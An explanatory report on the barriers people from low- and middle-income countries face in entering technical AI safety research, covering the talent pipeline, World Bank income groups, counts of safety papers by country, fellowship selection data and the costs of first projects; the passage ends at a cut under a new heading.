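# Entering AI safety research from low- and middle-income countries: barriers, career guides and regional programmes

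## Background: the route into AI safety research and the countries in question

Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes studying what goes on inside trained models (interpretability), testing what models can do and tend to do (evaluations), and looking for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves (oversight). Most of this work happens in a few rich countries. People who try to join it from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), where most of humanity lives, face costs, visa rules and a shortage of mentors that a student in Boston or Cambridge mostly does not. In recent years, people have written regional career guides and started local programmes to help them.

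*AI safety technical research*, a widely read career review by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places jobs in the field on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, which involves a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet, often by proving theorems, and there are fewer posts for them. The review also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and manage teams, from contributors, who carry out the research. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, while many contributors to empirical work are software engineers. Researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will help, so newcomers can expect someone to consider their work useless whichever approach they choose.

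Companies, nonprofits, university groups and governments all hire for this work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the literature on AI safety and AI ethics, draws on a list of 35 labs that includes companies such as Anthropic and Meta, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and one government body, the UK AI Security Institute. The companies are the best known, but their safety teams are small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Nonprofits may matter more to a newcomer. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people who had finished training programmes, found that most of those now working in AI safety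 were at nonprofits. This result is rough because the analysis covers only people who mention their programme on LinkedIn, and its author used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who counted as working in the field.

These employers cluster in a few cities, which people in the field call hubs. The main ones are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and 80,000 Hours also names Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston as places with some openings. None of these cities is in an LMIC. Remote work has become more common, but people who live near a hub still hear about jobs through chance meetings.

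Much of the route into the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. It took shape around Oxford in about 2010 and at first focused largely on charity for the world's poor. Over the next decade, many of its members came to believe that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that hardly anyone was working on the problem. Funding followed, chiefly from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), and AI safety programmes still depend on a few such funders. Student and city EA groups ran many of the early reading courses, and their members went on to run fellowships and careers services, including 80,000 Hours. This work of bringing people, money and institutions into a research field is called field-building. Many AI safety researchers have no tie to the movement, but someone in Lagos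 or Lima looking for others interested in the subject may well find an EA group first.

### The five stages of the talent pipeline

Field-builders describe a talent pipeline with roughly five stages: first contact, a course, a first project, a mentored fellowship and a paid job. An invented example helps show what each stage demands. Trang is 25, writes software for a payments company in Da Nang, Vietnam, and reads English well but seldom speaks it.

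Trang first learns about the risks of AI from a video, then follows a link to an online forum and reads for a few weekends. This is free, but she needs time and good English, since most of the introductory material is in English and the forums are full of jargon. Unlike a student at Oxford or Berkeley, who can walk into a campus group and ask what to do next, someone who starts with a video rarely has anyone to ask.

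Introductory courses are short, and many are free. In early 2025, OAISI, a student AI safety group in Oxford, ran one that took two hours a week for six weeks. Participants met in groups of five to eight with a facilitator and did all the reading during the sessions. Trang has no such group nearby, so she joins a course online. If her group meets at six in the evening in London in winter, it is one in the morning in Da Nang. She also has to speak and argue in her second language. The prerequisites for a technical course are a bigger obstacle. 80,000 Hours tells beginners to learn Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, and then some deep learning. Trang already knows Python, but the mathematics takes her most of a year of evenings.

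Next, Trang needs a first project that a stranger can inspect and judge, such as public code with a write-up of the results. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team once offered would-be research engineers a rough test, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. If that takes 300 hours, a student with a free summer can finish in under two months. Trang has about ten hours a week after work, so it takes her seven months, and she pays for the rented computing power herself. Most of all, she lacks someone who knows the field well enough to tell her in week two if her question is not worth asking.

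A mentored fellowship is a paid research placement of some weeks or months under an experienced researcher, and is often the last step before a job. The word "fellowship" is used loosely, and OAISI also applied it to its six-week course. One of the best-known mentored fellowships is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). For the ten-week round that ended on 4 December 2026, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

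So money is no longer the obstacle once a person is in, but getting in is still hard. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post last revised in September 2026, starts from the fact that fellowships, courses and projects all draw far more applicants than they can take. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone, without getting an offer: four on the general form, thirteen on the sections for particular mentors, two on a timed coding test and three on a trial task. The same post puts the acceptance rate at around 5 to 8%. MATS also required two references, which may be harder for somebody like Trang to find than the 22 hours, because her manager can vouch for her code but nobody who knows her can vouch for her research.

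Accepting an offer brings costs that a stipend does not cover in advance. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes how its writer, then living in South Africa, applied to every open fellowship, was rejected by several and got into MATS in mid-November. The following Monday, the writer resigned from a job and gave a landlady six weeks' notice. The placement went well, and the work earned a spotlight talk at the programme's closing symposium and became a conference submission. Still, the writer had given up a salary and a home for a temporary placement in another country. Trang would have to do the same and get a visa in time.

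**A paid job.** If the fellowship goes well, Trang leaves with three things she lacked at the start: a mentor who will recommend her, a piece of research, and acquaintances who hear of openings early. She still faces a hard job market. 80,000 Hours attributes this to a shortage of managers, since an organisation with nobody free to supervise a junior researcher cannot hire one, however good. Many employers match technology salaries in the Bay Area, where the median software engineer earned $222,000 in 2020, though universities pay less. Most of the posts are in the hubs, so taking a job may mean moving again, this time for years.

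Not everyone takes the stages in order. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in under a year, and it advises strong software engineers to apply for contributor posts straight away. Others do two or three fellowships in a row because they haven't found a job. The pipeline is still a fairly accurate list of what employers look for, and people who skip a stage usually already have what it would have given them, such as a PhD in place of the first project or a well-known supervisor in place of the fellowship mentor.

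### Low- and middle-income countries

The term LMIC comes from the World Bank, which sorts the world's economies into four groups by gross national income per person. That is all the income a country's residents earn in a year, divided by the population. As World Bank's *The World by Income and Region* explains, the Bank converts the figure into US dollars by a procedure called the Atlas method, which smooths out swings in exchange rates. It sorts countries afresh every 1 July on the previous calendar year's income, and then leaves the groups alone for twelve months even if better estimates arrive. It also raises or lowers the thresholds each year to keep pace with inflation. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives those in force from July 2026 to June 2027:

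| Income group | National income per person in 2025 | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa |
| High | more than $14,375 | Chile, Singapore, United Kingdom |

LMICs are all the economies in the table except those in the bottom row, the high-income group. The list that the World Bank used until June 2026 had 129 LMICs and 87 high-income economies. Income varies widely among LMICs. A country at the top of the upper-middle group has more than twelve times the income per person of one at the top of the low group.

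Six countries moved up an income group in July 2026 and none moved down. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the Philippines, Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia went from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo went from low to lower-middle. All six are still LMICs. Vietnam moved up because of its exports, with national income growing by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025. Jordan and Togo moved up largely because of statistical revisions. Jordan revised its national accounts, which raised the estimated size of its economy by almost 10%. In Togo, a new census cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised estimated income per person.

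A country's income group is a fair guide to its general level of salaries and savings, but a poor guide to one person's means. A change of group may not affect an applicant at all. Beltran (2026) writes in *The Philippines got an economic upgrade, but most wallets remain the same* that the change means little to Filipino families squeezed by inflation, debt and low wages. Trang's salary did not rise on 1 July either. Vietnam had just passed an average of $4,636 a year, which is less than MATS pays a fellow in one month. A country's average can also understate a person's means, since a senior engineer in Bangalore or São Paulo may be better able to afford a few unpaid months than a new graduate in Lisbon.

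The next big change to the group of LMICs may come from China. Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* (2026) described the country in October as close to high-income status, which clashes with its image as a champion of the Global South. In Chinese state media, People's Daily's *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026) replied that being high-income and being developed are different things. Once China crosses the high-income threshold, the number of AI safety researchers from LMICs will fall sharply because of the reclassification alone.

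"Global South" is a looser and more political term than "LMIC". It has no official membership list, so people often borrow the developing regions in the *Country classification* of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development: Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia apart from Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania apart from Australia and New Zealand. This list is based on geography and on how states describe themselves, so growing rich does not remove a country from it. Singapore and Chile therefore belong to the Global South but are not LMICs. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) still lists Singapore among developing economies, while the World Bank classes both countries as high-income, along with Uruguay and Saudi Arabia. Conversely, Ukraine, Serbia and Albania are upper-middle-income countries, and so LMICs, but hardly anyone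 would place them in the Global South.

The terms "LMIC" and "Global South" overlap enough that writers on AI safety careers often use them interchangeably, but they don't cover exactly the same countries. A programme for Latin America will usually admit Chileans, who are not counted as LMIC researchers. A fund for the Global South may turn away a Serbian whose savings are no larger than Trang's.

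## Counting how many researchers come from these countries

There is no register of AI safety researchers, so estimates of how many come from LMICs have to rely on other counts, usually of published papers or places on training programmes. Paper counts are easier to find, but they mostly show where people were working when they published rather than where they are from. Programmes could report where their applicants are from, since applicants fill in forms, but the best-known ones publish little data by country.

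### Papers by country

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that analyses a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Of these, 30% had authors at American organisations, 18% had authors at European organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese organisations.

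ETO's count of 45,000 articles is too high for a field whose company teams may be small even when combined. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out anything close to AI safety, and the model lets in some false positives. The prominent clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field criticise this wider use of "AI safety" and others welcome it. This breadth could make the shares for LMICs too high or too low. For example, the count may well include a lecturer in Hyderabad who writes about explainable models for reading chest scans, which does little to show how many Indians work on overseeing advanced AI.

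Subtracting the three shares, which add up to 60%, from 100% does not give the rest of the world's share. Some articles have no information about where their authors work, and ETO includes these in the total without assigning them to a country, so they end up in the remainder. The remainder also includes Canada, Japan, Australia and Singapore, which are rich, and excludes China, which is an LMIC. The three shares also overlap, because an article with one author in California and another in Beijing counts once for each country, so the remainder is actually larger than 40%.

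ETO's current figures, for 2019 to 2024, allow a rough check on how much is missing. The table below lists the five countries with the most articles in ETO's *AI safety*. The last column gives the share of each country's articles that are highly cited, meaning among the 10% most cited in their year.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Portion of its articles that are highly cited |
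|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 4% |

These shares imply a total of about 56,000 articles. The ten countries that ETO lists account for fewer than 32,000, even if joint articles are counted once for each country, which leaves about 24,000 with no author from any of the ten. Japan is tenth with 931, so no unlisted country can have more than that. It would take about 25 more countries publishing as much as Japan to account for the remaining articles. A few, such as South Korea, may come close, but 25 is not plausible. For a large part of the remaining articles, ETO probably could not identify any author's country.

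India is the only LMIC in the top ten apart from China, and its output grew almost sixteenfold in five years. So far, only 4% of its articles are among the most cited of their year, compared with 14% for both the United States and China. Citations partly reflect an institution's fame, so they are an imperfect measure of quality, but the gap is a reason not to treat India's 4% share of all articles as a measure of its influence in the field.

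ETO's successive editions are also a poor guide to trends. The American share of articles was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the current one. In the second edition, 30% of 45,000 articles is about 13,500. The current edition has only 11,829 American articles, even though it covers a later period and ETO reports that American output is growing. Either the database or the way of selecting articles must have changed between these two editions, so it is safer to compare countries within one edition.

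### Where researchers work and where they come from

ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. Where the author was born or educated makes no difference.

A hypothetical researcher, Lívia, grew up and studied in Recife, Brazil. Her first paper lists her university there, so it counts for Brazil. She then joins a research institute in Berkeley, and her second paper counts for the United States. She writes her third with her former supervisor in Recife, and it counts once for each country. ETO's method gives Brazil two papers and the United States two, while a count by origin gives three papers by a Brazilian. If her contract ends and she publishes a fourth paper as an "independent researcher", with no organisation or address, it may not count for any country. An American who publishes during a two-year stay at the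 University of São Paulo adds to Brazil's total.

Counting researchers by affiliation is the right way to find out whether Brazil has supervisors, laboratories and jobs in the field, while counting by origin is better for finding out whether people who grow up in Brazil enter the field at all. A fellowship that moves twenty Brazilians to California could raise the count by origin and lower the count by affiliation, so a funder who looked at only one would misjudge what the money had done.

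The two methods probably give very different counts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI talent works abroad. If AI safety is similar, the two methods would assign roughly two in five leading researchers to different countries. The share might be higher, since safety jobs cluster in a handful of cities.

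Counting people instead of papers also prevents a few prolific authors from making a country's research community look larger than it is. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, counted each country's individual authors and its first authors, who have usually done most of the work in this kind of research. The United States had 1,145 authors, of whom 304 (27%) had been first author at least once. The figures were 49 of 241 (20%) for China and 20 of 64 (31%) for India. India therefore had far fewer authors than the United States, but a similar share of them had led a paper. A count of papers alone would not show this, and the same method would work for technical AI safety.

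### What China does to the total

China and India together have 9,099 articles in ETO's current count, at most 16% of the total, and about three quarters of those are from China. An LMIC total therefore mostly reflects Chinese research. The count for China is also probably too low, because ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract.

Chinese researchers also work in very different conditions from people in most LMICs. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation in ETO's table, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies that publish most. A student at Tsinghua has supervisors, computing and employers close by, while a student in Kampala has almost none of these. Counting both in one figure hides the Kampala student's situation.

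The simplest remedy is to give two totals, one with China and one without. In ETO's figures, the total without China would be India's 4% plus the shares of the other LMICs, such as Brazil, Iran and Nigeria, none of which has more articles than Japan.

### Papers at the main conferences

A classification published in 2026 is narrower and closer to what the field means by technical AI safety. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract, keeping fairness and general reliability separate from safety. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

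The classification also searches the text of each paper for AI safety organisations and funders, and about 600 papers have a link to one. MATS was the main organisation for 48 papers, more than any other. But in 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had any such link. Most of the growth is coming from people outside the fellowships and nonprofits that make up the talent pipeline. Some of them may be at universities in LMICs, but the classification can't confirm this because it doesn't track countries.

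Adding countries to the dataset would take fairly little work, since the data and code are public and every paper links to its page on OpenReview, the site where these conferences handle reviews. The first step would be to match each author's institution, given on the paper's front page, to a country, and that country to its World Bank income group in the year of publication. The usual stand-in for a person's country of origin is the country of their first degree, which many authors list on their OpenReview profiles. This would misclassify an Indian who went to college in Boston as American, but it is much better than guessing from surnames. A random sample of 300 of the 2,328 papers would be enough, since an LMIC share of around 10% would then have a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

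Such a count would still miss workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Newcomers often publish there first, so the omission probably affects LMIC researchers more than others. It would not include Trang, whose code and write-up are on a public website.

### What the training programmes publish

A programme can ask applicants where they live and where they grew up. MATS has released more data about its applicants than most programmes. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that, of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 804 reached the third stage, mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 (5.7%) got offers. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants by gender and race. In the same round, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard, a difference well within chance. MATS's *C7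 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* adds level of education. None of these three analyses gives nationality or country of residence. Race can't substitute for either, because an applicant from Patna and an Indian American from New Jersey may choose the same racial category.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety work, lists participants' countries but not how many people came from each. Its mid-2026 round drew 571 applications, and the 26 people who finished came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. At least two of them were from LMICs, if "from" refers to nationality or home, which is unclear from the report. The previous round drew about 370 applications, and ARENA's list of countries for it includes Turkey and Argentina, so it also had at least two people from LMICs.

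SPAR, a part-time research programme that pairs beginners with mentors online, may draw a larger share of its participants from LMICs because nobody has to travel. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, counted 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025, but these figures do not show that share. There are more than 80 high-income economies, so the 55 countries could in principle include no LMICs, though they surely include many. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people, but does not break down either figure by country.

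Figures from earlier in the pipeline would be even more useful. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses online, meets most of its students before they have thought of applying to MATS. Community surveys such as the EA Survey can ask both where people live and where they are from. But they reach only people who have found the community and are willing to fill in a questionnaire, so they will tend to miss those who gave up early or never heard of it.

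### Few apply, few get in, or few stay

Even if these gaps were filled and the number of LMIC researchers turned out to be small, that number alone would not show whether few people apply, programmes accept few of those who do, or few of those accepted stay in the field. A hypothetical programme illustrates the problem. It has 2,000 applicants and 100 places, and half of its participants from rich countries are still in the field three years later.

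| Main problem | LMIC applicants | LMIC participants | Still in the field after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few apply | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| Few get in | 800 | 10 | 5 |
| Few stay | 800 | 40 | 5 |

All three rows end with five people, but the remedies differ. In the first, money should go to introductory courses and local groups. In the second, the programme should look at how it selects people and what applicants lack when they apply. In the third, the remedies are jobs, visas and support after the programme ends. A list of participants alone would not distinguish the first row from the second, because both have ten participants.

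To separate the three, a programme would need to ask every applicant for their country of residence and country of upbringing, report how many from each group passed each stage, and find out what participants were doing one and three years later. MATS already does much of this. It tracks applicants stage by stage, and MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* links applications to a 584-entry record of what alumni went on to publish. Adding country to this data would let MATS test whether people from LMICs drop out more often.

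Even then, acceptance rates are hard to interpret. If applicants from LMICs got offers half as often as others, that could mean that selectors undervalue them, or that they are less prepared because nobody nearby could mentor them. Comparing applicants with equal scores would help, but the scores may already reflect the disadvantage. For empirical research, MATS gives research skills 50% of the weight, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It then multiplies the research part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Someone who scores 8, 9 and 7 out of ten on the three parts gets 8.2 with directly relevant experience and 6.6 with distant experience. A good researcher in Nairobi who has spent three years detecting crop disease from photographs could lose those 1.6 points because they had no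 safety project to join.

References may work the same way. In the overview by MATS (2026), having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than having any other kind, and Trang has nobody like that to ask. The same overview found that scores on a timed coding test predicted admission in three successive rounds, but not how mentors later rated those admitted. Dropping such a test would do little harm, though it is unknown whether it has hurt LMIC applicants in particular. These things matter more as places get scarcer. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

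ARENA selected 35 people for its mid-2026 round, and eight could not come. In the previous round, nine of 34 could not. ARENA attributes this to a mixture of personal circumstances, which may or may not include visa refusals. If a programme recorded each person's country and reason for not coming, it would know whether it was losing people from low- and middle-income countries after selecting them, a problem that changing its selection process would not fix.

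"Staying" also needs a definition, since it can mean staying in the field or staying in the country. Lívia, who is in Berkeley, has stayed in the field but left Brazil. Kairos traced about 80 former participants to full-time jobs at AI safety organisations by using an AI agent to search for them and then checking each one by hand. The same search could also record where each person studied and where they live now, which would make it possible to count those who stayed in the field separately from those who stayed in their country.

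Part of the gap may arise because few machine-learning researchers of any kind come from LMICs. If so, safety programmes will receive few applications from there however well they recruit. Okolo and Raji note that most countries of the "Global Majority", a term close to Global South, are underrepresented at the leading AI conferences. China is the main exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks it first worldwide for both the number of AI publications and their share of citations.

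Chinese authors have a smaller share of the most cited work in AI safety than in AI overall. They appear on 31% of the most cited AI articles in ETO's *The state of global AI research*, but on only 18% of the most cited safety articles from 2018 to 2023. For American authors, the shares are 36% of the AI articles and 44% of the safety articles. The two sets may not cover exactly the same years, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In China, at least, something keeps researchers who already publish successful AI work from publishing on safety, or from publishing on it in English.

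Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) counts AI publications by the country of the author's institution. Adding up the figures for LMICs other than China would give a rough baseline, slightly inflated by joint papers. The conference data would give a better one, because more than 53,000 of the 55,794 papers are not about safety. Anyone who worked out the authors' countries for 300 safety papers could do the same for 300 of the others, matched by conference and year. If LMICs other than China supplied 4% of the authors in both samples, the shortage would be in machine learning as a whole, and universities would be the place to start. If the share were 4% in the general sample but 1% in the safety sample, there would be trained people in those countries who were not entering AI safety or not staying in it.

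## Learning the field and doing first research from home

A programmer in an LMIC can now go from a first course to a published research result without leaving home. The courses are free, many of the models to experiment on are free to download, and small grants can pay for computing. Paid time to do the work and the attention of an experienced researcher are much harder to get.

### From a first course to a public result

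BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then meet about eight others on Zoom for two hours with a facilitator. BlueDot runs groups across many time zones and tries to place each person in a group that suits them, so Trang, the software developer in Da Nang, might get one that meets in her evening instead of at one in the morning.

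Places on such courses are fairly easy to get. The organisers of the Better Futures Fellowship, another free remote programme, report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants across eleven rounds of AI safety courses, or about two for every five applicants.

Even a free course requires an internet connection that can support a two-hour video call. Okolo and Raji cite United Nations figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide. Most people who already write software are online, but power cuts and metered mobile data can still make live discussion difficult.

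After the course, learners can do a first project through BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which is also free and takes 25 hours. An expert meets with each group of about eight for an hour a week and comments on their progress. Each participant finishes by publishing a write-up. Some have reproduced findings from METR, and others have fixed faults in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research.

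BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the year's blog posts, including a reproduction of a study on whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and a post titled *High-Stakes Activation Probes on Indonesian*. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text, to find out what information those numbers contain. Indonesian is a sensible choice for someone who speaks it, since few researchers in Berkeley or London could check the data themselves.

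The course and the sprint together take 55 hours, or less than six weeks at Trang's ten hours a week. Reproducing a whole machine-learning paper would take her seven months and prove more to an employer. But a small result after six weeks lets her find out much sooner whether she likes the work and whether anyone finds it interesting.

Hackathons are quicker still, giving teams a few days to produce a short research report. Some teams join online, as one in Cali did for the event described in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. By November 2025, Apart Research, the nonprofit behind that event, had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports across 45 hackathons. That is about one report for every ten participants, and teams are usually much smaller than ten, so a large share of participants probably never submitted one.

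Places are much scarcer in remote mentoring. SPAR had 6,000 applicants for its latest round, and even if it accepts 600, nine in ten will not get a place. It does not require earlier research experience and asks mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, which some people can fit around a job. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many universities. Each mentor gives two to ten hours a week.

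Applying to several projects helps, though less than one might expect. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the acceptance rates for autumn 2025: 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, and people in these groups sent 1.5, 4 and 8 applications on average, the 13% would imply a chance of about 9% per application and acceptance rates of 31% and 52% for the other two groups. The actual rates were lower, probably because a weakness that puts off one mentor also puts off others. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so an applicant without a well-known referee may do best with a good project that few others have noticed.

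### What a first project costs

An interpretability project needs access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that people can run the smaller ones on ordinary servers without GPUs, the specialised chips used for most AI work.

A model's size determines what hardware it needs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes of memory, and one with 7 billion about 14. A model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which requires at least two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an H100 cost $20,000 to $30,000 in late 2024. Beginners therefore use small models and rent a GPU by the hour, or start with the free one on Google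 Colab, a service that runs code through a web browser.

A researcher evaluating a closed model instead sends questions to the developer's servers and pays by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

Prices change every few months, so these two budgets use assumed round figures. In the first, Trang tests whether a probe that works on English text also works on Vietnamese. She needs 40 hours on a rented GPU, including failed runs, which costs $80 at $2 an hour. In the second, she asks three closed models the same 500 questions five times each and gets 7,500 answers. If each question and answer together take 1,000 tokens, she pays for 7.5 million tokens, which cost $75 at $10 per million. Using another model to grade the answers roughly doubles the bill, to about $150.

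Both projects would fit the grants described in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Most are $50 to $100 for first experiments, with up to $500 available once the results look promising.

An evaluation can easily become more expensive. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for those tokens too. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the $75 becomes $750. Models also tend to break text in less common languages into more tokens. If Amharic takes three times as many as English, the $150 evaluation costs $450. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African AI evaluation projects, cites research showing that speakers of such languages pay more for the same useful output. Because providers charge in dollars, evaluations also cost more when the local currency falls.

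The cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. People who can work with older or smaller models benefit more from this than people who want to test the newest ones.

Lost pay is a far larger expense than computing. The table adds six months of lost pay to the cost of the evaluation project, using a junior software developer's pay of $700 a month in Vietnam and $400 a month in India. These figures are illustrative, not measured averages, because pay varies widely in both countries.

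| | Vietnam | India |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed monthly pay | $700 | $400 |
| Evaluation project | $150 | $150 |
| Project as a share of one month's pay | 21% | 38% |
| Pay lost by working half-time for six months | $2,100 | $1,200 |
| Pay lost by leaving the job for six months | $4,200 | $2,400 |
| Total cost, half-time | $2,250 | $1,350 |
| Total cost, no job | $4,350 | $2,550 |

Computing makes up 7% of the total cost of six months of half-time research in Vietnam and 11% in India. Lost pay would exceed the cost of computing even if salaries were much lower than assumed. Working half-time for six months means losing three months' pay, which is more than the $150 spent on computing for anyone who earns over $50 a month. If computing cost $500, lost pay would still be higher for anyone who earns over $167 a month.

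The $150 computing bill is still a serious expense for someone who has to pay it alone, though it is less than 1% of a month's pay for a software engineer earning the Bay Area median of $222,000 a year.

Grants mostly cover computing and model access, which are the smaller cost. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650, most of them for these expenses. The maximum is now $10,000. BlueDot's small grants for sprint projects do not cover participants' time, laptops or general AI subscriptions. BlueDot pays these grants as reimbursements, so Trang would first need to find the $150 and a card that works abroad. It cannot send money to countries under sanctions. For its wider grants programme, it warns that transfer fees and exchange costs may reduce the amount that arrives.

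A few grants pay for people's time. The directory Granted AI lists BlueDot career transition grants, which support people while they study and look for a role, but applicants must commit full-time. At the assumed salaries, $10,000 would replace 14 months' pay in Vietnam and 25 months' pay in India, so a funder could fund much more research time there than in London. But recipients would have to give up their jobs and might not find new ones when the grant ended.

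The alternative is to keep the job and work in the evenings. Ten hours a week adds up to 260 hours in six months, with no loss of pay. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes a harder version of this, volunteering for two AI safety organisations for about six months while continuing with paid projects. This produced some promising leads but no contract. A reader replied that the field may be selecting for people who can afford long uncertainty. Marais wondered whether that was partly appropriate, since the field depends on a small pool of donors and its jobs may be insecure anyway. But six months of unpaid work is a poor test of commitment, because the ability to do it also depends on savings. A developer who sends half of each salary to their parents may care just as much as one whose parents pay the rent.

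### Whether access to computing would be enough

Computing costs little in a researcher's first project, but it can limit their later work. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing. That estimate covers AI work in general, and training a large model takes far more computing than training a probe.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large international team writes for policymakers, came out in January 2025 and found little evidence on whether investment in AI infrastructure helps LMICs. It was unclear whether better access to this infrastructure would increase talent or whether the equipment would go unused for lack of skilled people. Large technology companies had also paid for AI courses across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but the report found no evidence that these had led to more significant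 AI models. That test is demanding and not very relevant to AI safety, since a researcher in Nairobi can find a flaw in a model that a company in California built.

The second and newest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), focuses on risks from the most advanced AI and has no chapter on the research gap between countries. The first edition therefore has the fuller discussion, but it does not settle the question.

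Bengio and colleagues consider open-weight models critical if people in poorer regions are to take part in AI development. They also estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Trang could not run the largest of these open models on a free GPU, but she could rent time on more powerful hardware. In the same chapter, they warn that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot recall it after release. A government that restricted open releases to prevent misuse would also take research material away from people like Trang.

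Access can also leave researchers dependent on whoever provides it. In the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues examined, Africans often contributed data, languages and test questions while outside institutions controlled the computing and the evaluation rules. The pattern was similar in a joint international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. The twelve projects are a small sample, and two of them did not involve running models.

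Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under evaluators' control while it lasts, but credits from a computing provider as only partly under their control, because the provider can withdraw them. For the same reason, $150 in cash is worth more to Trang than $150 in credits with one company. If she downloads an open model, she can also repeat her experiment next year, whereas a company may have retired a closed one by then.

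### Why removing one obstacle may not help

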